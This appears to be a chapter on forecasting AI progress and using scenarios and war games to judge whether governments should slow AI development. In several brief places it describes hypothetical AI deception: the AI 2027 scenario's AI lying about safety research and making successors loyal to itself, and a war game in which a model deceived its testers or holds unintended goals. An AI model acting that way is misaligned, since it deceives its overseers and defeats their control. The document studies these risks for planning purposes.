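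None of these tests looked for such a bias. It would be hard to detect, because a single outcome cannot show whether a slowdown cut the risk of an accident from 4% to 2% or only to 3.5%.

Using models from several laboratories is only a partial remedy, because the same law might restrict them all. The government can also ask the model about an identical rule for another industry and, if that forecast is more favourable, look for a good reason for the difference. As with human forecasters, it can check the model's short-term predictions, such as whether rivals will slow down within six months, before relying on its longer-term ones.

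## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

People have published forecasts of AI since the 1950s, but most concerned human-level AI, so for decades there was little to score them against. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, took a database of 257 predictions and compared the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that experts contradicted one another, and that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted dates 15 to 25 years ahead.

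Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error, though Gruetzemacher was still citing it in 2019. Grace noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data don't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for predictions based on "expert authority", a term that covered an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts. An expert who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

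Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 27% of those by other AI researchers, and 13% of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ in how soon they expected human-level AI, though nobody can yet say whose dates were right.

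Published predictions are also a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

### Forecasts that can now be checked

More recent forecasters have given numbers for the next year or two, which makes their errors much easier to measure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, and concludes that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think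 About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a different group, 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

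The first eight forecasts in the table were for the end of 2025. The next five were for later dates, but events have already overtaken them or may have.

| Forecast | Who made it | Date made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | AI Digest respondents | About the end of 2024 | 40.7% | About right |
| 1.1 on RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | AI Digest respondents | About the end of 2024 | 1.13 | About right |
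| 88% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | AI Digest respondents | About the end of 2024 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 62% on Cybench (hacking contests) | AI Digest respondents | About the end of 2024 | 82% | Too slow |
| 60% on OSWorld (simple computer use) | AI Digest respondents | About the end of 2024 | 72.6% | Too slow |
| $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | AI Digest respondents | About the end of 2024 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
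| 2% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem | AI Digest respondents | About the end of 2024 | 0.6% | Too high |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks | Most of the LEAP panel | 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd, for LEAP | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Median LEAP expert | 2025 | At least 33% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
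| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most of the LEAP panel | 2025–26 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
| $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | Before July 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem by about 2054 | Median AI researcher | December 2024 | Claimed in September 2026 | Too slow if the proof holds |
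| The AI 2027 scenario | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 70–90% of its pace by August 2026 | Too fast |
| No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Most forecasters | 2025 | None by October 2026 | Right so far |

The size of some forecast errors is uncertain. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a score of 33% for GPT-5.2, which the median expert had not expected until 2030, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026, after people had made their forecasts, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the 94% is not a score on the version Todd was forecasting. But the best score had already passed the 32% he forecast by the end of 2025, so he underestimated progress on the original version too.

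The mathematics forecast in AI Impacts' latest survey could be the biggest miss. The survey asked when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Nobody has formally validated the proof, and Todd expects validation could take several years. OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The Next Web reported in October that many of these come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that OpenAI says the rest could contain errors.

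Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, his Brier score on that question is 0.86. If the proof fails and no other solution appears in time, his score is 0.005. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is earlier than the researchers' forecast of 2054, although helping with a solution is easier than finding one.

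### Benchmarks, money and the economy

Forecasts of revenue were the least accurate. The three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, whereas many AI Digest respondents assumed it would double or triple. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Some may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but Epoch AI found little sign of this in their written reasons.

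Forecasts of little change in GDP and employment have done better. These results are compatible, because $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of American GDP. Forecasting no large effect was fairly easy, since national economies seldom change much in 18 months. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s would have made the same forecast as someone who expects it never to.

The AI Digest respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but a government that wants warning of dangerous capabilities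 can't assume that people who forecast benchmark scores well will also forecast those capabilities well.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 gives dates instead of probabilities, so it has no Brier score. The AI Futures Project measures the pace of real events as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, put the overall figure at about 65%.

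In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, and when its model accounts for this, it gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may be because the second grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. One of those benchmark predictions was a clear miss, with a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified and a result of 74.5%.

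The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, the project averaged them within categories such as computing and revenue before combining them, and got 58–66%. Treating all the predictions separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. The figure for time horizons was 104% or 66%, depending on whether the project used a typical curve from its original model or the curve it had published, which contained an error. The project also grades its own predictions, although it publishes the spreadsheet.

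Getting the pace of AI progress exactly right would not make the whole AI 2027 scenario likely, because each added detail could turn out differently. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail, and argues that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

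Some of the scenario's worst errors were about the companies and countries developing AI. It predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead, but the AI Futures Project now puts the real lead at two months or less. It also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened, although it was about right that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind. It assumed better security than the AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have.

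These errors matter when deciding whether to slow down. A laboratory with a nine-month lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. A planner who trusted the scenario because it got revenue and time horizons roughly right would have badly overestimated how long the leader could pause without losing its lead.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a longer record. He wrote it in 2021, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions. Seven of the nine for 2022 were completely correct, as were five of the ten for 2023 and seven of the 16 for 2024. He also expected some events later than they happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American controls on chip exports to China, which he expected in mid-2024, came in late 2022, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy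 about three years before he predicted. The record is impressive, but people remember this scenario because it did well and have mostly forgotten others from the same year.

### Why the slow forecasts fail first

We can learn that a forecast was too slow before its date arrives, but we can't learn that one was too fast until the date has passed. If someone predicts that AI will first reach a certain score in 2030 and it does so in 2026, we know in 2026 that the forecast was too slow. If they predict 2027 and AI doesn't reach the score until 2035, we can't see the error until the end of 2027.

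Counting only the milestones that have already happened can make well-calibrated forecasts look too slow. Suppose a perfectly calibrated group forecasts 100 milestones at the start of 2025, and gives each a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. At the end of 2026, about 20 milestones have happened, all before the median date, and nobody can say yet whether the other 80 will be late. Anyone who counts only those 20 will report that every forecast was too slow.

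The proper test is to compare the number of events that have happened with the 20 that the group expected by then. If 45 have happened, the group's forecasts were too late. An analyst needs the group's probabilities for early dates, as well as its median, to run this test.

This bias affects the table. Events overtook five of the forecasts before their dates, so those five could only have been too slow. Of the eight whose dates had passed, four were too slow, two were too fast and two were about right. These eight still lean towards underestimating AI, but much less than the full list does.

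Famous predictions often err in the opposite direction, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, grades the most prominent public claims. Of the five it had settled by September, one came true and four were too fast, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This record doesn't cancel out Todd's, because prominent claims are usually bold and only five had been settled. But it shows how much judgments of forecasters' accuracy depend on who chooses the forecasts.

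The remedy is to choose the questions in advance and report on all of them, including those still open. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) comes closer to this. It grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states what evidence would change each verdict.

### What the errors justify

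The misses are few, and many of them may have a single cause, the faster progress that came with reasoning models. Todd admits that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters who did the same would have been too slow on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all at once. By the formula used earlier for AI forecasters, nine misses with an average correlation of 0.7 would count for about as much as 1.4 independent ones. (The 0.7 is invented, since nobody has measured it.)

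The sceptical reading can't explain everything, however. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, held before the reasoning models existed, had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. So forecasters have underestimated progress at least twice.

Moving benchmark forecasts modestly earlier seems justified. A forecaster who expects that next year she will raise her probability for a given date should raise it now, and estimates have been moving earlier for some time. Sarma and colleagues note that the researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But many forecasters have already adjusted. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's panellists had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026, so correcting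 their new forecasts by the full size of their old errors would count the same evidence twice.

The case for revising forecasts of when AGI will arrive is weaker. Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks will improve slowly, and they should revise their forecasts. Others, such as Ege Erdil of Mechanize, expect it late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI, so a high score on FrontierMath gives them little reason to revise theirs.

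Widening a forecast's range may be more useful than moving its median earlier. Suppose a government's forecasters give a dangerous capability a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Shortening each time by a fifth changes these figures to 4, 8 and 16 years. Keeping the median but widening the range to a factor of three on each side gives 3.3, 10 and 30. If the government needs three and a half years to build a verification system, the wider range implies more than a 10% chance that the capability will arrive first, even if work starts now. With the shortened times, the chance doesn't reach 10% until six months after the system is finished. The wider range strengthens the case for preparing immediately, but it also makes it more likely that slowing down now would be decades premature.

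Giving more weight to recent trends would have helped forecasters in 2025. Many AI Digest respondents underestimated Cybench scores partly because they did not extrapolate from past ones. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But those who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing steeply guessed too high, and extrapolating recent revenue growth would still have produced too low a forecast.

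A recent trend can also mislead people about what will happen next. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI enthusiasts' hope that training on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, which faded during 2025. The AI Futures Project's timelines got longer during 2025, then shorter again in 2026. The recent trend deserves most of the weight when forecasting the next year or so of progress on a benchmark that a program can score, but much less for longer forecasts or for work that is hard to check.

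The last option is to trust some forecasters more than others. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public have expected the slowest progress, AI experts have done somewhat better, and company leaders have come closest, though their forecasts run a little too fast. He suggests assuming that what company leaders promise within six months will probably take six to 18 months. If one forecaster gave an event a 50% chance and another gave it 7%, and the event happens, then by Bayes' rule the odds that the first is the better guide rise about sevenfold. Ten more successes from the same trend would not each multiply the odds by seven, because they are not independent evidence.

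A correct forecast also doesn't show why the forecaster was right. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who expected the progress in mathematics, but when enough people make bold predictions, someone will be right by luck. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

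A government has reason to give superforecasters' predictions of next year's benchmark scores less weight than their record in politics alone would justify. That does not mean it should adopt the AI experts' estimates of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups gave very different probabilities of extinction even when both assumed AGI by 2070. Most of that gap comes from different views about what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the forecasts in the table test those views.

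## Building scenarios of how AI could develop

Beliefs about what happens after AGI arrives are hard to score, but people can write them out as scenarios in enough detail to see where they disagree and what each belief would mean for a plan. The difficulty is choosing a handful of futures to write about from the enormous number possible.

### Crossing two drivers

The simplest method uses two drivers, meaning uncertain facts that strongly affect how a plan works out. A planning group lists possible drivers, keeps the two that matter most to its decision and are hardest to predict, and picks two contrasting values for each. The group then writes a short account of each of the four combinations and asks how each of its possible actions would turn out in that scenario. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for example, looks at how advances in AI and trends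 in talent could shape jobs by 2030.

Suppose the American government builds scenarios at the start of 2027 from two drivers, the speed of AI progress and the degree of international cooperation. Fast progress means that AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2028, and slow progress means that this doesn't happen before 2035. Cooperation depends on whether China would accept or refuse limits on frontier development that inspectors can verify. A system for verifying the limits takes three years to build. The entries below are rough judgements about this invented case.

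| Scenario | Continue as now | Prepare to slow at a trigger | Slow at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, no cooperation | Works for now, and leaves years for safety research | Costs little, but nobody will join in when the trigger comes | Gives up benefits and probably the American lead, for little safety |
| Slow progress, cooperation | Brings the benefits but wastes an easy chance of a deal | Works well, because verification is ready years before anyone needs it | Safe, but postpones benefits years earlier than necessary |
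| Fast progress, no cooperation | A dangerous race | The trigger comes in 2028, when slowing would let China overtake | China overtakes sooner, and risk falls only if its developers are more careful |
| Fast progress, cooperation | Throws away the best chance to reduce the risk | The trigger comes at least a year before verification is ready | Works best, because both countries can build verification during the delay |

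No action is best in every row. Slowing down immediately is clearly right only in the last row, and preparing works well only if progress is slow. None of the actions works well in the third row, so the government should look for ones it hasn't listed, such as better security at its own laboratories.

The results in the table also depend heavily on the verification system taking three years to build. If the government could build it in 18 months, the system would be ready by mid-2028. Preparing would then do almost as well as slowing immediately in the last row, and would avoid the drawbacks of slowing in the first two. Finding a faster way to verify limits might therefore be more useful than further debate about which row is most likely.

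A grid like this works best when the drivers are outside the planner's control, but the American government can influence whether China cooperates. China may become more willing to make a deal if America builds a verification system, and less willing if America races ahead. Britain could far more safely treat cooperation between the two as outside its control. The drivers may also affect each other. Fast progress could make both countries less willing to cooperate, in which case the last row of the table deserves less attention than the others.

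Other uncertainties can reverse a judgement. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, shows this with a grid of nine scenarios, which combines three dates for AGI (in about five years, in about 20, or no AGI in view) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Combining them reveals effects that someone who studied speed and difficulty separately would miss. Most people worried about AI would prefer 20 years to five, but if making AI safe is easy, five years may be better because the benefits come sooner. For the same reason, slowing at once would lose much of its advantage in the last row above.

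Adding more drivers quickly makes the grid unmanageable. Hua and Belfield, who examined how well European competition law would work as AI develops, used variables with 486 possible combinations. They assessed the variables mostly one at a time, which takes less work but hides any effects the variables have in combination. Convergence Analysis puts the practical limit for reasoning through every combination at about four to six variables.

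### Removing the contradictions

Morphological analysis is a method for handling more variables than a grid can. The analyst lists the variables and the values each can take, then finds pairs of values that can't both be true and deletes every combination that contains one. Ten variables with five values each give

5^10 = 9,765,625

combinations. Reading them at one a minute would take more than 18 years without a break. But ten variables make only 45 pairs of variables, each with 25 pairs of values, so there are just 1,125 pairs to check. At the same speed, that takes about 19 hours. Every pair the analyst rejects removes 390,625 combinations.

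The number of combinations that remain depends heavily on how strict the analyst is. If she rejects one pair in ten at random, about 85,000 combinations remain on average, compared with about 425 if she rejects one in five. Real contradictions aren't random, so actual numbers will differ, but a small change in what counts as "implausible" can still remove most of the futures under study.

For example, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what technology on Earth might look like to distant observers, scored the consistency of each pair from 0 to 3 and kept only the pairs that scored 2 or 3. The researchers used the language model Claude to generate arguments about the pairs, but people made the final decisions.

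Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three or more values are combined. Any two of "A leads", "B leads" and "there is only one leader" can be true together, but not all three. Even a few hundred consistent combinations are too many to use, so analysts still have to group similar ones and write an account of each group.

### Four published sets

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) made its first AI scenarios in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts, and published them in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. AI had changed so much by then that GO-Science published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in 2026. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four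 written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses scenarios derived from a survey of experts.

| Set | How the scenarios were chosen | Scenarios | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | In 2023, five drivers with two values each gave 32 combinations; analysts cut these to 13 and experts voted for five. The 2026 set has six drivers, scored from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off (2026) | Developing and testing British policy |
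| Özcan and colleagues | Nine yes-or-no variables gave 512 combinations, which the team pruned and grouped | Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off | Testing policies against different futures |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Research literature, trends and interviews with nine experts | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | A common baseline for governments |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 variables gave 15,116,544 combinations, which the team reduced by finding clusters in experts' forecasts | Balancing act, accelerating change, shadow intelligent networks, emergence | Finding indicators and strategies for governance |

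GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead to it. In stress testing, they ask how a policy would perform in each scenario and what they would have to change. In the third, they add an unexpected shock and see which plans fail. The scenarios contain no action by the British government, to leave room for such tests.

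The choice of scenarios can determine the result of a policy test in advance. In GO-Science's 2026 set, the only scenario with the fastest progress also has the lowest score for international cooperation. An official who used the set to test a negotiated slowdown would find that it fails in the scenario where it is needed most. That result would follow from which five of the 15,625 possible combinations GO-Science wrote up. Rivals may well stop cooperating when progress is fast, but the set can't be used to test what a slowdown would achieve if they kept cooperating.

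The Centre for Future Generations describes how it selected its storylines in enough detail for outsiders to check. Its team started with 25 variables and kept nine that it judged largely independent of one another. It gives four rules for discarding combinations of these variables' values, and applying them strictly would reduce the 512 possible combinations to 210. The team made the rest of the reduction, to about ten storylines, by judging which futures were similar or relevant.

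Some of these rules are doubtful. The team discarded futures in which the United States and China race for AI before AI has sped up AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a top security priority without such gains. But governments can also race because they expect those gains. The team also left out futures in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. A reader who finds misuse in every future with powerful open models could wrongly conclude that such models always lead to misuse.

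Another rule excludes scenarios that combine a narrow American lead over China with a clear front-runner, unless there is an international agreement. The Centre calls the American lead narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and a front-runner clear if it is at least a year ahead of everybody else. Read literally, these definitions both apply if a Chinese developer has a year's lead over everybody else, so the rule excludes a future that a Western government might particularly want to plan for.

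Kilian and colleagues used experts' forecasts to decide which combinations counted as plausible. As Convergence Analysis points out, their four clusters are therefore only as reliable as those forecasts. The clusters usefully summarize what experts believed in 2022, but a future that none of those experts took seriously could not form a cluster.

Hobbs and colleagues vary only AI capability, so a government can't use their scenarios to compare cooperation with rivalry. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slower and continued progress by 2030, but thought a wide range was possible. The first scenario is already out of date. In it, progress largely stops at about the level of October 2025, when the evidence ends. Time horizons have lengthened considerably since then, so a stall would now start from a higher level. The fastest scenario assumes that each doubling of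 task length is 10% quicker than the last. The same assumption gave the original AI 2027 model an infinite time horizon within four years. It matters less here because Hobbs and colleagues don't assign the scenario a probability, but the scenario isn't evidence that such acceleration will happen.

None of the first three sets assigns probabilities. Their similarity is weak evidence that they cover the right possibilities. The Centre's advisers included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson, who built some of the best-known models of AI progress, and Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD's set. The Centre excluded people who worked in the AI industry, which protects it from commercial interests but also means that nobody who knew about unreleased models could correct the scenarios.

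### One path that divides at a decision

AI 2027 follows a single path of AI development in detail. To write such a story, a team starts from the present, describes the next few months, asks what each actor would do in response, and then moves to the next period. When it reaches a decision that could go either way, it writes a separate continuation for each choice.

In TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), researchers at the leading American company discover that their AI has lied about safety research and made its successors loyal to itself instead of to people. The evidence is not conclusive, and China is only months behind. The story then splits on whether the decision-makers slow down or keep racing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, one ending is human extinction and the other is an irreversible concentration of power.

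This construction suits the choice between continuing and slowing well because both versions are identical up to the decision, so a reader can trace how the choice leads to each later event. But the comparison is fair only if the later differences follow from the choice. If the writers also give one version better luck, the endings will exaggerate the effect of the choice.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes a criticism of this kind. It praises the scenario but considers only the racing ending realistic, and says that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, a government that slowed down because of the scenario would also be relying on very unlikely good luck. It would help to write four endings, showing each choice with good luck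 and with bad luck. For example, the company could slow down and still fail at its safety research, or race and happen to build a safe AI.

The AI Futures Project says in *AI 2027* that it was aiming for predictive accuracy rather than making a recommendation, but its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation. In the later scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that, under the plan, companies would have to be open about everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check what they are doing.

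Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what his team recommends. He calls the method "scenario scrutiny", because writing a policy out year by year exposes problems that are easy to miss in a list of proposals. The team has to say what inspectors would check and what happens if a company cheats. The team can test whether the deal would work once signed, but not whether either country would sign it. The same few people also write every actor's moves, whereas in a war game different players make them.

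### Nearcasting

Writing a scenario that runs to 2040 means guessing about many future governments, companies and technologies. In *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to make fewer guesses. Nearcasting means working out what people should do if the decisive events in AI happen in a world otherwise much like today's. In one of his examples, an imaginary company called Magma thinks it could develop transformative AI within about a year, using methods similar to those already in use, and has to decide how to make it safe.

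A nearcast about whether to slow down might begin with a laboratory discovering next month that its newest model can do most of its researchers' work. The laboratory has a two-month lead, security and laws are the same as today, and there is no international system for verifying a pause. People can find out now who in the company can stop the training run, which official the chief executive should call, and whether that official has the power to restrain the other laboratories. If any of these questions has no answer, they have found a gap that they can begin to close.

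Nearcasting can be useful even to people who don't expect AGI soon, partly because an early arrival would leave the least time to prepare. But a plan that works only with today's companies and technology may be useless in 2040. By then, a verification system might exist or AI development might have moved to other countries. In the invented American example, a nearcast would help with the two fast rows but help little with the slow ones.

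### The odds against a detailed story

If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. With 20 such steps, it is about 1%. But readers often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, because each event seems to explain the next.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

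Defenders of scenarios answer that the weak points a story reveals in a plan matter more than the chance of that exact story happening. Suppose that in the first three of the ten steps, AI reaches the government's trigger before verification is ready, China refuses to slow down, and the American lead turns out to be two months. Those three steps are enough to defeat a plan to slow down at the trigger, whatever happens in the other seven. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the plan is much more likely to fail than the full story is to happen. The plan could also fail in other ways.

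Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument from military planning. Defence planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding without first agreeing on how likely they are. This is reasonable as long as preparation takes few resources, but slowing AI development immediately would sacrifice too much to be justified in this way. The AI Futures Project also cannot rely entirely on this argument to defend AI 2027, because it set out to make accurate predictions.

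Scenarios are more useful for deciding what to forecast. Convergence Analysis recommends using them this way when a plan succeeds in some scenarios and fails in others. In the American example, the choice between preparing and slowing immediately depends on the last row, so the government should ask forecasters how likely fast progress is and whether China would then accept inspections. A forecast of benchmark scores in the slow scenarios would help it much less.

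### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Governments use scenarios. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found scenario development in 55% of the national AI strategies it examined. GO-Science says that departments across the British government have used its first set of scenarios, and the OECD says that its trajectories contributed to the International AI Safety Report. But none of this shows that the scenarios improved anyone's decisions, and at Shell, scenarios often didn't change the strategy.

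The experimental evidence on scenarios comes from outside AI and is mixed. In the early 1990s, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is an improvement for people who are too confident, as most people are. But in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that after experts had imagined detailed futures for Canada and Japan, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The experts who were otherwise better forecasters were the most affected, apparently because they could imagine more ways for each outcome to happen.

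Officials can correct that error by making their probabilities add up to 100%. It's harder to tell whether the scenarios improved the plan. A government could test this by giving the same problem to several teams and having only half of them use scenarios. Judges who don't know which teams used scenarios would then test all the plans against surprises that none of the teams had seen. A single department could at least write down its plan before each workshop and compare it with the one it adopts afterwards. If the two plans never differ, the scenarios are not affecting its decisions.

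## War games and role-play exercises

The people who write a scenario know why each government acts as it does, so governments misread each other only when the writers want them to. In a war game, different people play the actors, each with their own aims and information, and a referee decides what results from their choices. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent may well think of some of them. Tabletop exercises are often looser, with players taking on roles and discussing what they would do, sometimes with nobody playing the other side.

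*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares ways of thinking about where AI might lead. Avin argues that predictions from a single discipline tend to turn out badly, partly because each expert sees only part of the problem and misses how the parts affect one another. Surveys record what people think but not why. He considers workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and draw on data. Avin later helped create a well-known AI game, so he is hardly neutral, but his point about missed interactions applies directly to an AI slowdown, because a rival's response depends on what it thinks the slowdown is for.

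### One game from start to finish

Suppose a government wants to test a deal in which the United States and China stop large training runs and admit each other's inspectors. Ten people, two to a part, play the American government, the Chinese government, the leading American laboratory, its closest American rival, and the AI systems.

Each pair gets a page with its aims and some facts that nobody else knows. The leading laboratory wants to keep its lead, and knows that its newest model may have deceived the people testing it. The Chinese government wants to avoid falling permanently behind. It knows that its laboratories are four months behind, although the American players have been told eight. The pair playing the AI systems draw a card that tells them whether the AI has the goals its developers intended, other goals, or a mixture.

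Each turn stands for three months. The players negotiate, in private if they like, and hand the referee their moves in writing. She works out the results and tells each pair only what it could have observed.

In the first turn, both governments sign the deal. The Chinese pair also move their best engineers to a military site because they fear spies will steal their models. The referee tells the American pair about the move but not the reason. In the second turn, the Americans conclude that China is preparing to cheat, and let the leading laboratory resume training in secret. The referee judges that China has a 40% chance of finding out, rolls a ten-sided die and gets a 3, so China finds out. In the third turn, China leaves the deal. Neither government had planned to break it, but the Americans did so because they misread a precaution.

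In the debriefing, the players reveal their private information, and the referee asks what each of them believed at every turn. The Chinese pair might say that they would gladly have announced the transfer if the deal had included a way to do so, which gives the government a specific clause to add. But one of the Americans might admit that she took the risk only because the game was about to end, in which case the collapse is weak evidence of how governments behave.

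### What the AI games have found

In Intelligence Rising, a game by Avin and colleagues, teams play states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet and Baidu. Its facilitators have published lessons from 43 games over four years. International agreements and doubts about whether they would hold were recurring themes. Races between teams were destabilising, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises often mattered a great deal. These lessons are the facilitators' reflections on games they ran, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how likely it is.

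Accounts of single games are only anecdotal evidence. In one game with teams for the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, the US team led an effort that ended, after six years of game time, in an agreement to stop most work on AI capabilities. The referee recorded that China's player was experienced, put a lot of resources into secret moves from the start and gained a strong advantage in cyber operations. If a beginner had played China, the game might have gone quite differently.

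The AI Futures Project says about 25 tabletop exercises informed the AI 2027 scenario, but the scenario includes no tally of how those games ended. According to the project's *About Us* page, outside groups can request an exercise or run their own. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how one group of animal advocates played the exercise once unchanged, then wrote their own starting scenario and added roles such as meat producers and funders. Their version has four rounds and takes three hours.

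In RAND's "Day After" exercises on AI, 10 to 16 people usually play the American president's senior security advisers for two hours. They discuss a crisis, receive an update set a little later in the scenario, and discuss it again. RAND had earlier used the format to study nuclear proliferation and then, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, attacks on computer networks.

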